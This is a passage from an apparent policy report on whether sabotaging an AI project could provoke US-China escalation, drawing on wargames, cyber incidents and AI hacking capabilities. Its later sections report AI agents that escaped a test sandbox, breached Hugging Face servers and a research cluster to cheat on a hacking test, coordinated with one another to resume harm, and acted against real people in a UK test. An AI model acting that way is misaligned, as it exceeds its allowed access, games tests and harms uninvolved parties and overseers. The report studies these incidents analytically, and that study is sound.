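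Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's dangers to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

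This fits what Fuhrmann and Kreps found about nuclear programmes, but it is much weaker evidence. The players' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so those who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish. The runs were also short. RAND's Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per session. He stresses that the aim is to prepare people for such crises, not to predict what they would do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since run hundreds of these simulations.

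The larger problem with using *Two Moonshots* to study retaliation is that it includes no sabotage. The players respond to a rival's progress, so the exercise is about what might tempt Washington to attack. To learn how Washington would respond as the victim, researchers would have to tell the players that someone had corrupted the American company's model, and vary whether the players believed the model was decisive. Another scenario in the series is called *Cyber Surprise*, but the title alone is not enough to tell whether it involves sabotage of an AI project.

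The American discussion already includes military force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported the CNAS proposal for government rehearsals under a headline about bombing Chinese data centres. A Chinese official who read it might conclude that sabotage would begin an American military campaign rather than substitute for one, and that Beijing should respond to the first intrusion on that basis.

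### How far Iran can stand for China or the United States

Iran is in some ways a useful test of whether the value of a target is enough to provoke armed retaliation against sabotage. It is a proud and fairly capable state, its leaders spent decades on their nuclear programme and accepted severe sanctions to keep it, and they knew who their likely attackers were. The lack of a clear example of such retaliation from Iran therefore counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which any government fights when someone sabotages a project it thinks decisive.

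But Iran had strong reasons to hold back that China and the United States would not share. It had no nuclear weapons, its air force was old, and it faced two much stronger enemies that were looking for grounds to bomb it. Retaliating for Stuxnet with missiles might have provoked the attack Iran most wanted to avoid. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were in a similar position. In all of these cases, a strong state sabotaged or bombed a weak state's project, and weakness alone might explain the weak state's restraint. Washington or Beijing could retaliate without expecting defeat, although each would have to fear a nuclear war.

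The projects also differ in how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Fuhrmann points out that the Iraqi and Syrian projects each depended on a single facility, so one raid was enough, while an attacker would have had to destroy about six sites in Iran. A leading AI company can train models at several data centres and keep copies of its weights in others. An attacker would probably have to hit many places, or hit the same ones repeatedly, and each additional operation would make it harder for the victim to pretend nothing had happened. But AI hardware is mostly above ground and easy to find.

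No comparable case exists with the United States as the victim. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but they are not known to have sabotaged it.

China's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking it. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy Chinese nuclear plants and striking the plants with tactical nuclear weapons. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

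The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal and the two countries' troops had been fighting on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed the facilities. Moscow never attacked, so the case is evidence only of how China reacted to the threat. In October, China's leaders left Beijing and put their forces on alert. Some feared that the aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators to the capital was cover for a surprise attack.

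## Whether restraint would hold in a crisis over Taiwan

In 1969, a plane carrying diplomats frightened Chinese leaders. Finding foreign hackers in an important network during a Taiwan crisis could cause similar alarm, whatever the hackers' purpose. Nobody knows how Washington or Beijing would react, because the two have not had a military crisis since they developed cyber weapons in the mid-2000s. But each has often accused the other of hacking in calmer times, and Americans have simulated several crises over the island.

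### How each side has responded to the other's hackers

US administrations have mostly treated Chinese hacking as a crime. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for industrial espionage. In March 2025 it charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and employees of i-Soon, an ostensibly private company that hacked on the government's instructions. The Treasury has also imposed sanctions, including on the Beijing company Integrity Technology Group in January 2025.

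Investigators also disable hackers' tools. MeriTalk reports that in August 2026 they seized the web domains behind two hacking platforms, which left both inoperable. According to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*, the Justice Department linked the platforms to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said their targets included NASA and the Federal Reserve.

Most of these cases were about spying. Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state-sponsored group, is more worrying because some of its targets, such as water utilities, have few secrets to steal. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) traces its intrusions to mid-2021, on the US mainland and on Guam, a US island in the Pacific with large military bases. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The United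 States and four allied governments published a warning the same day.

The US government later cracked down on the network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used. The group has since built a new one, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group has used the new network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. In *The Cyber Gap*, a 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour.

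President Trump has described hacking between the United States and China as mutual. On the way home from a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters he had said to Xi Jinping, "we do plenty. It's a double-edged sword." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, Adam Segal complains that such remarks undermine deterrence. They do, but they also suggest that an American president can learn of serious Chinese intrusions and regard them as normal.

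The reaction to the latest breaches has been similar so far. In early December 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US officials had become more confident that hackers tied to China were responsible. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes a leading Democrat in Congress who called the news "a call to action", by which he meant rebuilding the federal agency that defends civilian networks.

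China has mostly responded to alleged American hacking with public accusations. In 2022 it accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of stealing information from a university that does military research, and in 2023 it accused the United States of hacking earthquake monitoring equipment. It came closer to an indictment in April 2025, when police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*).

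The most relevant accusation came in October 2025, when China said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack* reports China's claim that the NSA broke into employees' phones in March 2022, used stolen credentials to enter the centre's systems in April 2023, and attacked its internal networks with 42 hacking tools from August 2023 to June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), China said damage to the centre's facilities could have disrupted communications, finance and power supplies. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the claims.

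China's Ministry of State Security said the Americans had been preparing to "disable and sabotage" a timing system. If this is true, Beijing responded to preparations for sabotage of critical infrastructure by removing the intruders, repairing its defences and issuing a statement. But The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports that Western commentators see such accusations as attempts to deflect criticism of China's own hacking. Neither China's allies nor private security firms corroborated this accusation, although a Chinese government team published a technical analysis. If the ministry exaggerated what it had found, the case is weak evidence of how China would respond to real sabotage.

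Volt Typhoon is better evidence. American officials have believed for years that Chinese hackers were preparing to disrupt basic services, yet the United States has not responded with armed force, which shows more restraint than tolerating theft. However, the hackers have not yet switched anything off. A government can remove a dormant intruder with little loss, but if a data centre fails, it has to respond to actual damage.

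### Access as a threat

China normally denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon and has blamed a criminal group. Chinese officials seemed to depart from that denial in December 2024, at a secret meeting in Geneva with members of the outgoing Biden administration. They linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

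The Journal's article, which Schneier quotes at length in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, describes the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission. According to SecurityWeek, they concluded that China meant to scare the United States out of getting involved in a conflict over Taiwan.

That would fit the later work of Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese military strategy. Her article *Strategic Substitution* (2022) and book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) examine how China hopes to pressure a nuclear-armed opponent in a limited war. China has given a large role to cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles, which could hurt the United States without starting a nuclear war. Other states have instead threatened to use nuclear weapons first or built forces that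 could win a conventional war.

If China values its access to American networks as leverage, it has a reason to hold back early in a crisis. Once it uses that access to shut down American ports, it can no longer offer to leave them alone, and the United States will start finding and removing its hackers. China might therefore save its access until the United States is about to intervene.

But the threat works only if American officials believe it, and if they do, they will be quick to suspect that China is carrying it out. AI data centres need electricity and often a local water supply, and Volt Typhoon has targeted both power and water utilities. If a data centre lost power during a crisis, Washington might not know whether China had attacked an AI project or had begun to cripple the country's infrastructure. The United States could then respond as if to the larger attack, even if China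 had wanted only to delay the project.

The Geneva meeting also offers some evidence on whether a saboteur could explain itself privately to the victim's leaders. It is encouraging that the officials present agreed on roughly what China was saying. But they had to interpret hints, even with no crisis under way, and someone told a newspaper about the meeting within months.

### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

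A government that finds intruders needs to know what they were planning, but often it can't. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, by Ben Buchanan and Cunningham, examines what this uncertainty might lead to if the United States or China discovered the other's hackers during a crisis.

A serious cyberattack needs long preparation inside the target's network. A state can build and test a missile at home, but hackers who want to shut down a power station must first get into its network and learn how its systems work. The US military calls this operational preparation of the environment. To the network's defenders, it usually looks just like espionage. Espionage can also turn into preparation for an attack, and there is some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began as spies.

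For this reason an intruder can't easily reassure its victim. Even if the intruder promises only to gather information, the victim knows it could change its mind later.

Buchanan and Cunningham expect the hackers to have been in place for months or years before the crisis begins. The crisis might start with something other than hacking, such as a collision between two military aircraft. Both sides then search their networks more thoroughly because they expect trouble, and they find more intruders. Ideally, a government would investigate and clean up its systems before deciding how to respond, but in a crisis it may think there is no time.

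Several things could push leaders towards the worst interpretation:

- They may fear that their forces won't work if they wait.
- They already suspect the other side because of whatever caused the crisis.
- Surprise can turn into anger, which makes people readier to take risks.
- Senior officials may be alarmed by an intrusion that specialists consider routine, and the specialists may not be in the room.

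Even then, leaders might not use force. They could decide that a cyberattack wouldn't do much harm, or take the threat seriously but have stronger reasons to avoid a war. Others might use force mainly because they already wanted to, and treat the intrusion as one more reason. Buchanan and Cunningham count a cyberattack as a use of force, so some of the escalation they worry about would not involve kinetic retaliation.

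American officials have long known about the danger. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, hackers got into US military logistics and communications networks, and a general on the Joint Staff worried that someone could use the access to delay a deployment. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant to gather intelligence. In 2018 the first Trump administration gave commanders more freedom, partly because they had become confident that they could control escalation.

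A 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science says that cyber spying and cyber attacks rely on essentially the same methods, and that a hacker can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. It also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis or a war. It does not discuss whether a victim might mistake reconnaissance for an attack, and Buchanan and Cunningham found no PLA text that does.

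This silence has two possible explanations. Chinese officers may have considered the risk and judged it small. Liu Yangyue, a scholar at a Chinese military university, used some of the same incident data as Western researchers to argue that states don't inevitably assume the worst when somebody hacks them. Or the officers may have overlooked the problem, which Buchanan and Cunningham think more likely. In that case, Beijing might not realise how its hackers would look to Washington during a crisis, and might be quicker to misread American hackers. Buchanan and Cunningham call their conclusions tentative and say the evidence doesn't clearly show whether intrusions would lead to force.

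Much of the Chinese evidence is now more than ten years old. As of 2020, China had never officially and publicly blamed another state for a cyberattack, and Buchanan and Cunningham thought it was probably worse than the United States at tracing intruders. China has since blamed the United States repeatedly, and Dutch military intelligence now thinks China's offensive capabilities are probably on a par with America's, according to *Not Out of Control* (Herpig 2026). A more capable China should be less likely to mistake a criminal for the NSA. But the statement on the time centre shows that China can be willing to accuse the NSA of both spying and planning sabotage.

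Chinese leaders may also have difficulty keeping track of their own hackers. Herpig argues that Beijing still controls its hacking campaigns but tolerates quite loose oversight so that it can run many at once. Provincial offices assign tasks, and contractors do some of the work. If Washington demanded to know who was inside an American AI company's network, Chinese leaders might sincerely deny an operation they hadn't heard about.

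China's past restraint may have had little to do with hacking. Until recently, China would have expected to lose a conventional war with the United States, which was a good reason not to use force over an intrusion or anything else. Buchanan and Cunningham warn that this reason is weakening as the military balance evens out. It is also weakest near China's coast, where a war over Taiwan would take place.

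### Two simulations of a Taiwan crisis

In autumn 2021, the think tank CSIS ran 20 crisis games about Chinese pressure on Taiwan, which it describes in *Shadow Risk*. The games were set in 2027 around Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands about ten kilometres from the Chinese mainland. In the scenario, an exploding gas pipeline damages a Chinese fishing boat, Chinese media blame Taiwanese separatists, and China extends its air defence zone over the islands and fires missiles into the sea during exercises. Taiwan asks the United States for help.

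In ten games the American players could choose long-term measures, such as stationing more forces in the region. In the other ten they had only immediate ones, which ranged from sending intelligence aircraft or ships to a "blinding strike" that combined hacking and electronic warfare with a limited conventional attack. The researchers recorded what the players chose and how risky they thought it was. In a second round, the American and Chinese players moved at the same time.

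| | Long-term measures available | Immediate measures only |
|---|---|---|
| Most common choice, first round | Announce a long-term increase in forces (33%) | Announce escorts for ships and aircraft to Kinmen (50%) |
| Typical change, second round | Stronger response, such as sending warships near Kinmen | Milder response, such as moving aircraft to existing bases (60%) |

Players who avoided a confrontation at first became more willing to have one later, a pattern CSIS calls shadow risk. If real governments behave the same way, past restraint is a poor guide to the next crisis. Putting up with Volt Typhoon for years might have made officials less patient with the next operation.

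At least part of the result could simply be movement towards the middle, since players who began with a mild measure had plenty of room to go further and those who had already announced escorts had more room to step back. With only ten games in each group, some movement of this kind would not be surprising. The games also provide no direct evidence about sabotage, because China's pressure was mainly military and nobody attacked an American computer system.

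The second exercise, CSIS's *Red Kraken* in July 2026, did involve attacks on the United States. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The scenario began in summer 2027 with a large Chinese exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that helps run them. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. At each stage, the agent targeted whatever the Americans had left exposed. It first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then moved on to companies that provide logistics software, and finally tried to corrupt the data that such software relies on, including training data.

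*Red Kraken* measured how well the American players spread their defences and how much delay an attacker could cause, but it did not test escalation. The published account describes only defensive choices by the American team, and CSIS lists escalation risk among the variables that later games should explore. An agent trained on Chinese hacking operations is also a better guide to what Chinese hackers might attack than to what Xi Jinping would do if the United States retaliated.

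The exercise still suggests what else might be happening when an AI project is sabotaged. CSIS points out that disruption at a few ports could occupy senior officials while they worked out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. A failure at a leading AI company in the same week could look like part of the same campaign.

### A worked example of misreading

Suppose an American AI data centre fails and investigators find Chinese hackers in its systems. The hackers may have meant only to slow the AI project, or they may have been stealing from it when the data centre failed for an unrelated reason. But the president's advisers also have to consider the possibility that China is preparing for war.

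The numbers here are invented. Suppose the advisers think a failure together with an intrusion is three times as likely if war preparations are under way as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, they should triple the odds they previously gave to war preparations.

| | Calm times | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war preparations beforehand | 2% | 30% |
| The same as odds | 1 to 49 | 3 to 7 |
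| Odds after the discovery | 3 to 49 | 9 to 7 |
| Chance after the discovery | about 6% | about 56% |

The discovery is the same in both cases, and the advisers reason equally well. After it, advisers in calm times still think war preparations are very unlikely and can leave the matter to the police and the company's engineers, while advisers in the crisis think war preparations are more likely than not. A saboteur who had watched Washington respond calmly to ten such discoveries in peacetime could therefore badly misjudge how it would respond to one during a crisis.

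The figure of three may be too high for a crisis. If Chinese hackers have been inside American networks for years, finding some of them isn't very surprising, and investigators will find more when they look harder. According to AsiaOne, the Financial Times reported in early December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic said the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems. China might also be more tempted to sabotage an AI project during a crisis even if it had no plans to go to war. If the discovery were only 1.2 times as likely with war preparations as without them, the chance of such preparations would rise from 30 percent to just 34 percent. Advisers would be much less alarmed if someone explained this to them in time.

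They would have other evidence too. An invasion of Taiwan would need large numbers of ships and troops and a lot of fuel, and American satellites would probably detect the build-up. If nothing was moving in the ports opposite Taiwan, a broken data centre would be weak evidence that an invasion was coming. A blockade or a missile attack might give less warning.

The example also leaves out any conversation between the two governments. In 2020 they had a general defence hotline, set up in 2008, and another for cybercrime with China's Ministry of Public Security. They had none specifically for cyber operations in a crisis, although Washington and Moscow did. Talks between the American and Chinese militaries about cyber operations looked possible in 2013 and 2014, but the indictment of the PLA officers derailed them. Even with a hotline, Beijing might not answer. China's defence minister declined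 a call from the US defence secretary when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. If Beijing did answer, it would presumably deny any war plans whether or not it had them, although a detailed explanation of the intrusion might help.

Leaders' wish to avoid war matters more than any of this. A president who saw a 56 percent chance that China was preparing for war would not necessarily attack, and if he thought a nuclear war possible, he might want far stronger evidence before using force. If he would move ships and aircraft out of danger at 40 percent but would not strike first even at 90, the discovery would lead only to an alert.

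But China would see the alert. Its analysts would have to decide whether American ships were leaving port to escape an attack or to begin one, and the crisis would already have made them highly suspicious too. If they had also found American hackers in a Chinese AI data centre, and knew that people in Washington had discussed bombing such places, they would have more reason to expect an attack. Either government could still stop at this point, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969. But by then Moscow and Beijing had been talking for weeks about how to avoid a war, and they had no doubt about who had made the threats.

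## Whether a record made by human hackers fits operations run by AI

People carried out nearly all the operations in the incident data. The Dyadic dataset ends in 2020 and the EuRepoC dataset ends in the spring of 2024, both before anyone had publicly documented a large intrusion run mostly by AI. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, choosing each step and using software tools. An attack run by agents might do more harm than past attacks. A government whose AI project failed under such an attack might not know who was responsible, and might have less time to talk than Moscow and Beijing, which had weeks in 1969.

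How much this matters depends on why victims held back. If they did so because most attacks were weak, as Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control suggests, they may respond differently to stronger ones. AI changes less if they held back because they feared a war.

### Three limits on human hackers

The most direct argument that AI will make cyber operations stronger comes from Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper. Michael Sulmeyer was the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber policy. He observes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic, but that attackers have almost always used them tactically, without the broad and lasting effects that theorists expected. He blames three limits:

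- **Unpredictable effects:** Attackers have struggled to predict with confidence what an operation will do.
- **Classification:** Attackers have had to work through complex rules about who may know which secrets.
- **Scarce experts:** Sophisticated attacks need highly skilled people, and attackers have struggled to assemble enough of them to work at scale.

Sulmeyer expects AI to affect all three, but mainly the shortage of experts, which he thinks has done the most to keep cyber operations tactical. He therefore concludes that AI, and agents in particular, will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve.

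This is plausible, because agents replace skilled labour more directly than anything else. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and gives this as one reason hacking played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Secrecy rules are harder for AI to remove, since officials still have to decide which people or models may see a plan. AI could make prediction easier or harder, since an agent might study a target more thoroughly than a person would, but the agent's own behaviour is also hard to predict.

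AI's effect on escalation depends on which limit it eases first. There would be fewer accidents if AI mainly made the effects of attacks more predictable. But if it mainly supplies more hackers, a state could attack more often and more ambitiously while knowing little more than before about what each attack would do.

### What AI agents can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long various hacking tasks would take a human expert, then measures the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a February 2026 estimate shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year instead of threefold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos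 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to them. AISI cautions that such results don't show how models would do against well-defended systems.

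Hacking also takes less skill than it used to. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of hacking puzzles, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an AI agent sold to the public. It solved each in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total, though these puzzles also had no defenders.

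Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It finds that the ability to exploit software flaws made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built stronger models since.

States are already using AI agents in cyber operations. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan that the Israeli security firm Dream analysed. Up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted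 the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems, but named no culprit and reported no disruption.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the test problems may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found ways out of their isolated test environment, shared discoveries with each other and looked for answers on other companies' systems.

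Over the weekend of 11 July, the AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They were trying to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents also overloaded an internal software service at OpenAI until it failed on 4 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold. A foreign saboteur would have wanted such a delay, and during a Taiwan crisis officials would probably have blamed China for it at first.

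Something similar happened at AISI, a British government agency, which disclosed that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one developer refused malicious code that the model had submitted, and AISI found no resulting harm. An investigator who traced that attack would have arrived at the British government, even though it had not approved the agents' actions.

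Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are poor evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary use. They are better evidence about agents a state might build to attack rivals, because such a state would also have to remove safeguards against hacking.

### More damage, and whether it would be more precise

AI agents weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off by making speed easier to achieve. OpenAI's agents had credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions a day after they first ran code there. That speed would help a saboteur stop a rival's training run before it finished.

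Still, all the AI-run intrusions described here took information, and none wrecked anything comparable to Iran's centrifuges. Joshua Wallin of CNAS told Breaking Defense (2025) that Claude would probably not help much with an intricate attack like Stuxnet, which also needed physical access, but would help with attacks at scale. His doubt about intricate attacks is now dated, because models have improved so much since November 2025. An attack like Stuxnet would still need physical access, but that wouldn't protect a data centre that an attacker could shut down remotely.

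A more capable attacker could also cause less of the accidental damage that Fischerkeller worries about. An agent that understood a data centre thoroughly might stop a training run without disrupting the grid that supplies a nearby hospital, and the victim would then have less reason to retaliate.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this hope, at least for now. OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with the test. One agent stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems, but resumed when another agent told it to. Some other agents refused to take part. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Developers can therefore largely control this behaviour, but an attacker can't simply copy those settings,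 because they discourage intended attacks as well as unintended ones.

AI also helps defenders, and CNAS judged in September 2025 that it had so far helped them more than attackers, though it warned that this might change. Leading AI companies should be among the best defended, because they have the strongest models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a saboteur could instead attack the utility that supplies a data centre's power or water, which would put the public at more risk. Just Security points out that regional utilities already struggle to follow ordinary security advice.

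The evidence suggests that cyber operations run by AI would be more severe than those run by human hackers. AI systems have become much better at breaking into computer systems, while the case that they would make attacks more precise is still mostly theoretical.

### Many attacks at once

The evidence that AI will increase the number of attacks is stronger. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they began using AI models for some of their work. A shortage of skilled hackers no longer limits a state to a few targets.

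More operations mean more chances for one to draw armed retaliation. If each operation independently has a one in a thousand chance of drawing it, the chance that at least one of n operations does is 1 − 0.999^n. The incident data can rule out only rates well above one in a thousand.

| Operations | Chance of at least one armed response |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Real operations aren't independent of one another, and victims get used to a high volume of them. Taiwan's government recorded 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Lee heard officials and business people there mention the 2024 figure with little alarm. If AI only adds more spying of this kind, the table greatly overstates the danger.

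Sabotage differs from espionage because the victim would notice the number of failures. Human hackers might need a long series of operations to hit all of a leading AI company's data centres, and each operation might be small enough for the victim to overlook. AI agents could attack all the sites in the same week, and a president would find it hard to treat five failed data centres as five separate technical faults. More attacks therefore probably raise the risk of escalation when the sabotage is visible, but there is little sign that they do so for espionage.

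### Time to decide

CNAS warns that attacks run at machine speed from start to finish would make it harder for people to de-escalate. Just Security describes one way this could happen, in which an operation spreads too far or seems to target nuclear command systems, and causes a crisis before anyone can explain its purpose.

A fast attack doesn't require a fast response. If a data centre failed in ten minutes, the president could still take a week to decide what to do, as long as nobody expected a worse attack to follow. Few leaders would expect one after losing a training run in calm times, but many might during a blockade of Taiwan.

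AI can also give leaders back some time by speeding up investigations. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and worked out what had happened in hours instead of days. In the crisis that Buchanan and Cunningham describe, a government that could investigate this quickly might finish before its leaders had to respond.

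Faster preparation could both lower and raise the risk of escalation. If AI agents could prepare an operation in days, rather than the months or years hackers now take, states might keep access to fewer of each other's networks in peacetime and would have less reason to use that access before they lost it. But they would then break in during the crisis, when an intrusion looks most like the start of a war.

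Leaders would lose the most time if governments let AI agents retaliate without human approval. According to Just Security, the White House promises in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. That is not a promise to automate retaliation, but CSIS's agent could already change targets after each American move, and two such agents might exchange several attacks before either president heard of the first. No real case has tested this, so the argument that AI will leave leaders less time is plausible but weakly supported.

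### Who did it, and whether anyone meant to

Hugging Face learned what the intruding AI agents had done well before it learned whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent system had run the intrusion from end to end. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model was still unknown at that point. OpenAI's security team linked the intrusion to one of the company's models on 20 July, after an alert about OpenAI's own systems, and the company announced this the next day.

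AI therefore speeds up the forensic work, but a government deciding whether to retaliate mostly needs to know who gave the order. The AI's developer can sometimes help with that, as Anthropic was able to do in exposing the Chinese campaign because the hackers were using its product. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. AISI found that the best of these models had narrowed their lag behind leading closed models in hacking ability to between 4 and 7 months. Lee adds that operations using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies that make the models don't report criminal misuse. Dream never established which model the intruders in Taiwan had used.

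Agents can also make it harder to tell who did what by building on each other's work. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by using another model's progress against the same target. If a Chinese spy agency broke into an AI company and a criminal's agent later used the same opening to wreck something, investigators might blame China for the damage.

On balance, the evidence suggests that AI will make it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack, though faster to reconstruct it. This doesn't necessarily make war more likely. Americans want less retaliation when they are unsure who attacked, and leaders who wanted to avoid a fight could accept the explanation that a rival's AI had acted without orders. That explanation has been believable since July 2026 because it has been true at least once, but a saboteur could also offer it falsely.

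OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and chose to share them, and Hugging Face had little reason to doubt the account. A Chinese company whose agents had got into an American data centre by accident during a blockade of Taiwan would probably need Beijing's permission to admit it. Washington would then have to decide whether to believe the admission, perhaps without being able to check the records.
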